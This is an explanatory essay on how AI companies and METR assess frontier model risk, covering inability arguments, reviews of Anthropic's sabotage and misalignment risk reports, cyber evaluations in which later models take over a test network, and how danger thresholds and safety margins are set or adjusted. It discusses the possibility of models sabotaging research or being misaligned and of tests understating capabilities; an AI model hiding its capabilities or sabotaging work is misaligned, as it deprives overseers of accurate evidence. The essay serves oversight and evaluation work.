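In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Companies have since had to give up parts of that argument. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

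METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how much risk assessments now depend on evidence from outside the original tests. In a May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report.

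METR changed its mind because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations. METR also noted that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. The public had been using the model for about three months by then, so the lack of reports was some evidence. A company can't use that kind of evidence before it releases a model, or at all if it keeps the model internal.

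In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. METR's best guess was also that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

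METR's judgement therefore still rested mainly on the models' inability, even as that became harder to demonstrate. If tests understate what the models can do, that judgement is less secure than it looks. It also becomes outdated quickly. At the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would have grown by about 85% between mid-July and METR's publication on 20 October.

An inability argument can be correct when it is made but soon become outdated. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy network supported this. By December, however, two later OpenAI models were taking over that network in every completed run.

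### What if every model looks dangerous?

Large allowances for understatement can make a test useless. Those in the worked example multiply to about 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks, and multiplying that by 30 gives eight hours. If a company treated eight hours as its danger threshold, almost every frontier model since then would trigger an alarm, and the score would no longer help the company decide which models needed stronger safeguards. Staff might also learn to ignore the alarms.

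Some of this excess comes from poor arithmetic. The sevenfold budget allowance came from the strongest models and is probably too generous for Sonnet 4.5, since older models gain less from extra tokens. Multiplying several cautious allowances adds to the excess. If an evaluator sets three equally uncertain, independent allowances so that each has only a 5% chance of being too small, their product has only about a 0.2% chance of being too small, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

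Better tests would shrink the margin further. An evaluator who had already used 50 million tokens could drop the budget allowance, reducing the total from 30 to about 4. Testing every month would reduce it to about 1.8. Requiring wider margins for weaker tests would give companies a reason to pay for stronger ones.

An alarm also doesn't have to block a release. At Google DeepMind it leads to a closer analysis, and at OpenAI the first doubts about Astra led to stricter security and a partial pause. These steps are much less disruptive than withholding a model, so a company can tolerate some false alarms. If careful testing still leaves a margin so wide that it includes every model, the tests can't rule out the danger, and the company needs to show that its safeguards work.

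Companies set their own margins and can change them, which is the harder problem. Google DeepMind, for example, may update an alert threshold if it decides that a model that has reached it is still far from the critical level and poses acceptable risks. The update could correct a badly set threshold, or it could be a way to dismiss an inconvenient warning. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if companies published the size of each margin in advance and explained any later change. They could also compare past margins with what the models turned out to be able to do. If a company had repeatedly underestimated its models, it would then have to justify not widening the margin for the next one.
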